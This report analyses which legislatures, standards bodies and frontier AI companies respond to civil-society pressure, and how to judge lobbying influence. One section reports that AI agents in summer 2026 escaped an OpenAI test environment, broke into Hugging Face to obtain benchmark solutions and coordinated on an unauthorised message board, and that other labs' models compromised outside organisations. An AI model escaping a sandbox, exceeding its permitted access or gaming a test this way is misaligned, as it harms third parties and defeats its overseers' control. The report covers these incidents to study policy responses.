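# Which legislatures, standards bodies and AI companies respond to civil-society pressure on frontier AI

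## Who presses for rules on frontier AI, and which bodies decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies train them, and governments have been arguing since about 2023 over what those companies should have to do before and after they release a model. Many civil society groups have joined the argument. These are organised groups outside government and business, such as campaign groups, unions, charities and professional bodies, whoever funds them. They cannot change a model or its release themselves, so they have to persuade or compel a body that can. This report calls any such body a venue, whether it is a legislature, a standards committee, a company board or an attorney general's office.

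### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Legislators define the term more precisely, using computing power, revenue or both. California's law of September 2025, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), treats a model as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its drafters first defined large developers by computing power and then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

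The European Union's threshold is ten times lower than California's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts it at 10^25 operations for models with "systemic risks". European regulators can also designate smaller models directly, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a company can count as a frontier developer in the EU but not in California.

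Few companies develop frontier AI, however the term is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five companies at the frontier of computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to about 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, adding Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at roughly five to eight. It is hard to say exactly which companies belong in the group, because some, particularly Chinese ones, publish models that anyone can download and that are not far behind the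 leaders. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated in September 2026 that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by about four months.

### The groups and what they ask for

Some groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode, work mainly on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The groups' demands are fairly technical. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to set measurable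 danger thresholds and accept independent audits. It also wants Anthropic to restore a pledge to pause development and OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to override the company's safety advisory group.

Two funders pay for much of this work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the restrictions Tallinn favours, including speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. These go well beyond anything in SB 53.

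Digital-rights groups start from how governments and companies already use AI, such as for face recognition in the street, automated decisions about welfare and surveillance of critics. They ask for disclosure, for ways to contest a decision and sometimes for an outright ban on a use. A coalition of 150 European groups worked on the EU's AI Act with these aims, according to *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* by CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil-society organisations. Only 17 percent of respondents to CIVICUS's survey said that their organisations try to influence how others develop, deploy or regulate AI, though about a third would like to. Consumer groups overlap with digital-rights groups but rely on existing law about unsafe products and misleading claims.

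Unions, which are funded by members' dues, care about job losses, monitoring at work and a say in how employers introduce AI. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and found that governments were investing in AI skills while neglecting workers' rights. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, whose foundation funds work on AI, notes that only 39 of the 135 governments protect workers.

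Child-safety groups want limits on what chatbots may say to minors, and liability when a product does harm. State attorneys general have taken up the cause. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. It has also been hardest on this issue to tell who is civil society. Several child-safety nonprofits endorsed the proposals of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, then learned that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it and OpenAI was funding it, according to a San Francisco Standard story relayed in Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. At least two groups withdrew. Josh Golin, who directs the nonprofit Fairplay, had declined to join after finding out about OpenAI's role, and said that parents,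 advocates and health professionals should settle the rules instead.

Conservative and religious groups have joined the push for rules more recently. An open letter from a coalition led by the group Humans First asked President Trump to require safety testing of frontier models before release, modelled on aviation certification and the control of nuclear material. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories included Steve Bannon, the former Tea Party organiser Amy Kremer, and dozens of pastors and local activists. The signatories' organisations have different kinds of funding. One signatory works for the Institute for Family Studies, a donor-supported think tank, and another for the 1776 Project PAC, a political committee. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed, which weakens the letter as evidence of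 a separate conservative demand.

In *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics, Gage (2026) adds a camp missing from this list, the "AI populists". They care less about what AI is than about who holds power over it. They press their case mainly by opposing data centres. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Not everyone in the camp thinks data centres are the right issue to focus on.

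### Where they disagree

The oldest dispute is over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophe. Gage's earlier edition of *The AI Factions* observes that one side uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, while the other uses it to mean preventing bias and discrimination. People who work on present harms complain that work on catastrophe takes up the money and attention. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harm to people. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on India, told CIVICUS that funders will pay for guardrails or a safety institute, but that there is no money for research suggesting that the police may not need AI at all.

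The catastrophic-risk side would answer that a harm large enough to kill thousands must be prevented because nobody can compensate for it afterwards. To an outsider, the divide between the camps is less clear in practice than in their rhetoric. The Future of Life Institute now also grades companies on current harms, including military use and their handling of incidents such as suicides after conversations with a chatbot. Audit requirements and whistleblower protections serve both camps.

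Advocates also disagree about how much to ask for, and this split does not follow the first one. SB 53, a transparency law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide whether to release a model. Others want outside evaluation. Illinois has approved a bill that requires it, while the drafters in California and New York removed similar clauses, according to CSIS. The Humans First letter goes further and demands testing as a condition of release. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Supporters of transparency say that such laws can pass, and that regulators need the information before they can write stricter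 ones. Supporters of prohibition reply that publishing a plan does not stop anyone from building such AI.

### The argument about money

Critics say that a few rich people pay for the campaign against catastrophic risk and that it therefore speaks for them. They are largely right about the funding. Besides Moskovitz and Tallinn, the donors now include an AI developer, Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI guardrails. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain.

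Friendlier observers have made a narrower complaint. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects that Public First Action, which need not name its donors, has passed at least $5.5 million of their money to super PACs. These American committees may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates. Two groups on the other side of the debate also hide their donors, but at the time of writing Transformer had found only Public First Action passing such money to super PACs.

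The replies vary in quality. In response to the charge that such giving neglects the American democratic institutions that made the fortunes possible, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the organisation does fund domestic work and that other donors already serve the area comparatively well, The Next Web reports. That defends the choice of causes but hardly addresses who gets to choose. Public First Action points to public opinion, and polls do show that Americans broadly favour safety measures. The most telling reply is a comparison with Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants one federal law to override the states' AI laws. It took $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Gage.

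The comparison shows that both sides draw on concentrated money, which does not make either side accountable to anybody. According to Gage's figures, super PACs in the safety and populist camps had outspent the pro-industry side on the midterm elections by 6 November 2026, with $44.4 million against $27.9 million. By contrast, the groups that CIVICUS surveyed named lack of funds and of trained staff among their main obstacles, and some could not pay to travel to the meetings.

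### The bodies that decide

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists many actors with some influence over advanced AI, including chip suppliers and the media. Those with formal authority to decide fall into three groups, and the table splits the second because its two parts work very differently.

| Venue | Who decides | What it can bind | How an outsider can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
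| Legislatures, with the executives who sign and enforce their laws | Elected members; governors and presidents in the US can veto | Every company that meets the law's definition | Testimony, written evidence, public consultations |
| Standards committees | Technical experts and national standards bodies, mostly by consensus | Nobody directly; a law or contract can give a standard force | A seat on a national committee; comments on public drafts |
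| Intergovernmental forums | Governments | States that ratify a treaty; declarations bind nobody | Consultations, observer status, invitations |
| Companies | Boards, chief executives and controlling shareholders | The company itself, until it changes its policy | Shareholder proposals at listed companies; seldom any formal route at private ones |

Legislatures have the widest reach, and some write laws that allow outside input after they pass. Under SB 53, any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, although the office is only required to review reports from developers and may choose whether to review those from the public. The state's Department of Technology must also advise each year on whether the law's definitions are still suitable, with input from "stakeholders". The AGORA text lists academics, industry, open-source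 developers and government bodies as examples of stakeholders. It does not mention campaign groups, but it does not exclude them.

Executive branches can also extract promises from companies without a statute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December 2026 as their deadline for hiring an external auditor.

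Standards committees write the detail that laws leave out. Standards are voluntary on their own, but legislators often refer to them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. In the EU, following a harmonised standard, which is one requested by the European Commission, creates a legal presumption of compliance once the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Professional bodies have an advantage in standards work because it is slow and suits people with technical training whose employers will pay for their time.

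Intergovernmental forums mostly produce pledges. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. Two public consultations before the Paris summit of February 2025 drew more than 11,000 contributions, according to Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro in *Civil Society* (2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final declaration. Access to these forums is uneven, and groups from poorer countries told CIVICUS about travel costs, visa refusals, meetings held in English and patchy remote access.

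Companies can change their own rules fastest because they need no one else's agreement, but they can reverse those changes just as quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. An outsider's formal rights depend largely on whether the company is publicly listed. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are listed, SpaceX listed in June 2026, Anthropic has filed to list, and OpenAI has postponed its listing, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*. Outsiders without shares depend on whatever channel the company chooses to offer. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way for the public to contact them with each new model, but they do not have to reply.

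## How to judge whether a body responded to pressure

Attribution means judging how much of an outcome the pressure caused. When a government or a company does what campaigners asked, the campaigners tend to take the credit. They may deserve it, but the decision might have come anyway because the companies or voters wanted it, or because something frightening had just happened.

Political scientists have worried about how to judge influence since at least the 1950s. Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) reviews their attempts to measure lobbying in the European Union, and most of its points also apply to AI. It treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. A group may therefore get what it wants without having influenced the outcome, or lose but still have prevented something worse.

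### The steps, in order

Judging whether a body responded starts before its decision, with a dated list of the group's demands. Each demand has to be specific enough for a stranger to check, such as "require an annual outside audit" rather than "take safety seriously". The list should include demands the group expects to lose and mark the ones it cares about most. Without such a list, people tend to reconstruct their aims from what they got. Dür warns that interviewees read later knowledge back into past events, often without realising it.

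Once the venue has acted, the evaluator records how far it moved. Five levels of response are enough for most purposes.

| Level of response | What counts | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The venue lets outsiders into a meeting, consultation or committee | The public consultations before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Public statement | The venue takes a position that binds nobody | The declaration at the end of that summit |
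| Voluntary commitment | A company or government makes a promise that it can withdraw | The safety policies that companies promised at Seoul in 2024 |
| Binding rule | The venue adopts a law, or something else with legal force | California's SB 53 |
| Enforcement | An authority investigates, sues or penalises someone under a rule | Eight state attorneys general suing OpenAI in October 2026 |

The examples only illustrate the levels, and pressure may or may not have caused them. Bills are the easiest to misplace in the table. A bill introduced by two members counts as a public statement by those members, and the legislature has not responded until a committee or chamber acts on it. A subpoena is at the low end of enforcement because it compels a company to hand over information without establishing that it broke any rule.

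The evaluator then lists other possible causes of the decision and estimates what would have happened without the pressure. The best evidence is usually something the venue wrote before the campaign began, such as an earlier draft or a promise. If there is none, the evaluator can compare the venue with a similar one that faced no campaign. Writing the estimate as a probability, even a rough one, helps because two people who call something "likely" may have very different numbers in mind.

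An evaluator also has to check later whether the gain lasted. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a fight over American mining waste. In 1997 the Interior Department's chief lawyer issued a restrictive opinion, which environmentalists praised and the mining industry failed to get Congress to undo. President George W. Bush's appointees rescinded it after 2001, so an evaluator who stopped in 2000 would have recorded a win. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) revisits all the issues in the book to check whether the winners are still the winners. Twenty years is too long to wait in frontier AI, where four leading companies have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

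### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a campaign group makes ten asks of a legislature, the final law meets five, and the group reports a 50 percent success rate. But three of the five were already likely before the campaign started, because the government's first draft contained them. That leaves two asks the campaign may have won, for a corrected score of 20 percent. Arguably, the three likely asks should be excluded from the denominator too, since the group had little to win there, which would make the score two out of seven, or 29 percent.

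Giving each ask a probability is better than labelling it "already likely". Suppose each of the three likely asks had an 80 percent chance of success without the campaign, and each of the other seven had a 10 percent chance. The expected number of successes without the campaign is then 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.1. The group got five, so the campaign seems to have added about 1.9.

If the chance for the seven harder asks is 30 percent instead of 10, the expected number becomes 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.3 = 4.5, and the campaign's estimated contribution shrinks to 0.5, although nothing about the campaign or the law has changed. The answer depends mostly on a guess about what would have happened without the campaign, which is a good reason to put the guess in writing where others can dispute it. Even if the guesses are right, luck alone would often move the total by one in either direction.

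The calculation also treats all ten asks as equally important. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20 percent of its issues, but on every one that matters to it, which he would call quite influential.

### Three methods from research on lobbying

Process tracing follows the steps from a group's activity to the decision. The researcher looks at what the group wanted, what it did, whom it met, how officials reacted, whether the text changed and whether the group was pleased with the result. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles relied on the group's access to key decision-makers, the presence of its ideas in the decisions, and timing.

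The method suits a single law, because a researcher who knows the details can weigh one explanation against another. But it tends to underestimate influence, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence and a strict researcher will take a gap to mean that there was no influence. The interviews are also a weakness, since lobbyists like to claim impact and officials like to deny being influenced.

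Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what the venue decided. The 50 percent in the invented example is a crude version of it. The method can be used across many decisions, and it can detect influence that nobody saw, including structural power. A company has structural power when governments depend on its investment, products or expertise and adjust their plans before it lobbies. But the method tends to overestimate influence, because it counts every outcome a group wanted as the group's influence, even if the group didn't cause it. Groups can also distort the results by asking for more than they want, or for things they know are coming.

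In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall compared several measures of the distance between groups' positions and policy outcomes, and found that the choice of measure affects the findings. One technique compares groups in pairs and scores which one's position was closer to the decision. Dür objects that it penalises groups with extreme demands, even if they moved the outcome a long way. Applied to frontier AI, it would count against the organisers of the Superintelligence Statement, who want a ban, and would overstate the influence of anyone who asked for roughly what was going to pass.

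Reputational surveys ask the groups themselves, their rivals or expert observers who was influential. These surveys are cheap and can in principle cover every channel of influence, but they measure perceptions of influence. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that they were weak and business was powerful, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse. Baumgartner and colleagues tested a famous ranking of this kind, *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" list of Washington lobbies. They counted how many listed organisations were on each side of an issue and found practically no correlation with which side got what it wanted.

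Process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it, so Dür suggests combining methods, though he offers no rule for what to do when they disagree. For frontier AI, process tracing will have to be the main method, because there have been too few decisions for errors to cancel out. Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, call the evaluation of advocacy "a form of trained judgment" rather than a scientific method. They are probably right that judgement is unavoidable, but it is easier to check if the asks were listed beforehand.

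### How often lobbying changes policy

Baumgartner and colleagues used a random sample to find out what usually happens in lobbying, because most accounts begin with a striking case. They selected organisations from American federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, including many that never reached a vote. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

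Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. The researchers judged the change significant on 27 of the other 40 issues and modest on 13. A campaign for a new rule might therefore start from odds of about three in ten within two years and four in ten within four.

Even those odds may overstate a campaign's chances, because they count a change from any cause. On 22 of the issues, rival sides were pushing for different changes, so a particular campaign was less likely to get the one it wanted. Somebody was lobbying on every issue, so the odds also don't show what happens without pressure. On the other hand, the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that a window longer than four years might have pushed the success rate above half. Unlike most issues in the sample, frontier AI also has few established federal programmes for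 anyone to defend. But the absence of rules is also a status quo, and some companies spend heavily to keep it.

The side with more lobbying money, campaign contributions, members or other resources won only 45 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. Rich organisations often attracted rich opponents or allied with poorer groups. The president's position mattered much more. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration pushed against the status quo, but on only one of the eighteen where it defended the status quo. Anyone who claims credit for a federal AI rule should therefore have to say where the White House stood.

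Even a random sample does not show what a lobbyist caused. To measure that effect, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments in two state legislatures. In one, a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran briefed randomly chosen legislators on randomly chosen veterans' bills. The legislators assigned to him cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills selected for his briefings. He could have advertised those 13 cosponsorships as wins, but the rate without a briefing was 16.3 percent. When a legislative staffer gave the same information, support rose by about four percentage points after statistical adjustment.

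The other three experiments used emailed or posted research sheets and counted supportive tweets. They also found no effect, but so few legislators tweeted that only a large effect would have shown up. None of the experiments tested a campaign that lasts for months or begins before a bill exists.

Lobbying may matter more before a bill reaches a vote. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of which organisations supported or opposed each bill. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially lobbying against them. It did not seem to win votes in committee, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. An evaluator who looks only at the final vote could miss most of the influence, particularly that of opponents.

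### Company support and elections

When frontier developers already want a rule, its adoption is weak evidence of anyone else's influence. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. If Congress passes a measure to slow development, both the companies and the groups that have long asked for one will have got what they wanted.

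Company leaders may themselves have changed their position partly because of campaigners or their own staff, in which case their support is part of how the pressure worked rather than a competing explanation. Testing this would require process tracing, which would examine when the leaders changed their position, who had been talking to them and what they still opposed in private. Company support is also not always enough. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump dismissed the calls and described the fear of an AI takeover as a "hoax".

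Public opinion can also give legislators a reason to support AI rules, even if no campaigner has pressed them to. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, in which 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked to choose, 80 percent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

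The electoral reason may be weaker than the poll suggests, because people can call a problem urgent and still vote on other issues. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. It also relays The Intercept's finding that the two biggest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped. The Intercept attributed the pullback to public hostility to data centres and to AI itself. If so, legislators had less to fear from the industry's money by the autumn, which might also explain a vote for AI rules. One check is whether members not up for re-election behaved differently.

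### The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on computers) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents, with some of the usual safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a program meant only for installing software packages, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

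OpenAI published a longer technical report on 26 August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

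The research group METR released its own assessment the same day, which MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal answers.

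Anthropic later reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models connected to the internet (Mondaq, 2026). Meta made a similar disclosure. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. Later in September, the research lab Transluce found signs that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

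Officials reacted quickly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September. The same day, two House members cited the Hugging Face breach in announcing a bill on rogue AI agents. Nearly any rule on frontier AI adopted since then could be partly a response to these incidents, so a campaign that claims credit for one has to show what effect it had beyond theirs.

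Dates help show whether a bill was a response to an event, but people often read them carelessly, and the announcement date alone can mislead. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, announced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. News of the breach therefore cannot explain the drafting, though it may have helped the bill's prospects. In an August interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu argued that Congress had to pass the bill that year because of the hacks.

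*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions several things that could each have prompted the bill. It cites the breach, an earlier case in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, and a poll in which 86 percent of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability. It also includes endorsements from campaign groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The endorsements show that these groups liked the bill, but to show that it shaped the bill, a group would need something like a memo or a marked-up draft from before 13 July.

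OpenAI's disclosures are an example of pressure for something that was already likely to happen. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to explain what had happened, including one from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But OpenAI had already promised on 21 July to share more details once its investigation was complete, so the August report is weak evidence that the calls worked. The calls may have had a narrower effect, in prompting OpenAI to announce on 29 July that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI may already have been arranging that, though, and the dates alone can't show whether it was.

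Britain is an imperfect comparison. Members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems, and the government rejected them even though it knew about the same incidents. Alarming events evidently do not produce rules by themselves. In September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. This is strong evidence that ControlAI influenced the text, and the incidents may help explain why an MP took up the bill then. Explaining content and timing separately will often be fairer than giving one cause all the credit, including in claims about ControlAI's wider outreach to politicians or the concessions that attorneys general obtained from OpenAI.

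### Who reports the victories

Much of the evidence about campaigns comes from the campaigners, who have members and donors to satisfy and seldom publish case studies of their losses. Suppose twenty groups each press for a different rule, and each rule has a one in ten chance of passing whatever the groups do. About two of the rules will pass, and the groups that pressed for them can claim success even though they had no influence. A reader who sees only those two claims will conclude that the tactics worked.

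Dür notes that an organisation may instead play down its influence to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. Researchers and journalists also bias the evidence by picking dramatic fights, which is why Baumgartner and colleagues say they sampled at random. No one has a random sample of campaigns on frontier AI. The nearest substitute is to ask each group to list everything it requested, including requests it lost or dropped, and to compare the list with what it told its funders at the time.

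That would still miss proposals that never appeared. Dür observes that studies starting from the European Commission's published proposals overlook initiatives that lobbyists killed beforehand, and so underestimate the lobbyists' influence. Similarly, if an AI company persuades officials to leave a clause out of a first draft, there is no bill, vote or press release to look up.

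## What a small number of developers and closed procedures do to outside pressure

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and some of the bodies that could restrain them meet in private. Research on nuclear power, biotechnology, banking and oil suggests that a small industry is in some ways easier for outsiders to press than a large one, and that closed procedures protect it better against some demands than others.

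### Why a few companies organise easily

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why small groups organise more easily than large ones. People who gain from a lobbying campaign usually gain whether or not they helped pay for it, so they are tempted to leave it to others. In a small group, though, one member may gain enough to make paying worthwhile anyway.

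Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $5 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. But each company could sensibly spend millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning for a $5 benefit.

Rules like this have concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The political scientist James Q. Wilson expected them to pass only when a "policy entrepreneur", such as a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, took up the cause of people who would not organise for themselves. The usual example is American car safety. Congress regulated the industry, which had about four large manufacturers, in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked it in a book and General Motors admitted having him investigated. Companies in this position will probably be involved at every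 stage of a decision, but they do not always win. A rich donor can also get round Olson's problem by paying for a campaign that its beneficiaries would not fund themselves. Much of the work on catastrophic AI risk is funded this way.

### Structural power and its limits

Companies have structural power when a government depends on them. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan that treats this dependence as mutual. Ireland built its growth on American technology companies, so any Irish government had to consider what those companies wanted. The companies also came to rely on Irish tax policy, and on Irish ministers to argue their case in the European Union.

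Large investors do not always get their way with governments. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government kept its bargains with German carmakers but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, which had become unpopular after the financial crisis. BMW and Bayerische Landesbank were both big German companies, but the government's plans for growth needed only the carmaker. A company's size is therefore a poor guide to its structural power. A better guide is whether the government's plans depend on that particular company and whether another could replace it.

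Expertise gives companies a similar advantage. Culpepper notes that handing an issue to a committee of experts favours business, because companies appoint many of the experts or employ them as managers. Outside groups can reduce this advantage by bringing their own engineers, if decision-makers will listen to them. Populist politicians have attacked the advantage more crudely, by rejecting experts altogether.

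### When the companies split

When an industry has only a few companies, campaigners can name them all and a legislature can cover them with a narrow law. A narrow law may also be easier to defend. In Switzerland, business associations united against a proposed inheritance tax and said it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. The press took up the argument, which helped turn public opinion against the tax. Opponents would find it harder to make that argument against a law that exempts small firms.

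Companies do not always stay united. When David Cameron's government made clear that it would impose structural reforms on Britain's large banks, each bank focused on the problems the reforms posed for its own structure. Culpepper, who takes the case from Scott James's research, concludes that governments can sometimes play companies off against one another. But the banks split after the government had decided to act, so the split can explain the details of the reforms better than the decision to impose them.

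The oil industry is a better example of one company breaking with its industry early. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes how BP's chief executive called in 1997 for companies to consider policy on climate change. BP and Shell both left an industry lobby that had been dismissing the problem. When Greenpeace and other groups launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil in 2001, they could tell drivers that it was worse than its competitors. The split made the campaign easier to explain, but it did not stop the drilling, and BP remained the largest oil producer on Alaska's North Slope.

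Campaigners may do better by pressing a company's customers, who can drop a product and stay in business. For example, strategy+business reports that in 2004 Nordstrom and H&M, neither of which raised sheep, joined an animal-rights group's boycott over shearing practices in the Australian wool industry.

Genetically modified food is the clearest case. Britain and the United States had similar movements against it, but *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) found that the British movement effectively closed the British market in the late 1990s, while the American one had a negligible impact. The paper attributes the difference partly to how the chain of companies from seed to shop was organised, and partly to the culture within it. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) had already argued that the industry's structure was a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe.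 A few supermarket chains sold a large share of Britain's food, much of it under their own names. Some of the world's largest biotechnology firms then cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions (Schurman and Munro, *Fighting for the Future of Food*).

### Getting in and getting a decision

In a closed procedure, outsiders cannot see the papers or attend the meetings, and sometimes they cannot learn who takes part. Opening the procedure gives them a chance to speak, but the body may still be unable or unwilling to do what they ask.

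Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared movements against nuclear power in four countries. It separately assessed how open each political system was to outside demands and how capable it was of carrying out its decisions. It classed Sweden as open and strong, France as closed and strong, the United States as open and weak, and West Germany as closed and weak. A strong, closed government can ignore protesters and build the reactors, but protesters who cannot change a weak government's policy may still be able to obstruct it.

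In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi argues that the features that make a state open to outsiders often also make it weak. Federalism, separate branches of government, a poorly coordinated civil service and referendums all give outsiders more places to intervene, but they also create veto points, where one person or body can stop a decision. Kriesi therefore expects movements in weak states to block policies more often than they win new ones. New policies are hard to win in strong states too, because a government able to grant a demand can also resist it. Classifying states this way involves some judgement, and Kriesi counts West Germany as fairly open because of its federalism and powerful courts.

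Companies can also use veto points. A campaign for a new binding rule may be well received in an open legislature and still lose, because its opponents have many chances to stop the bill.

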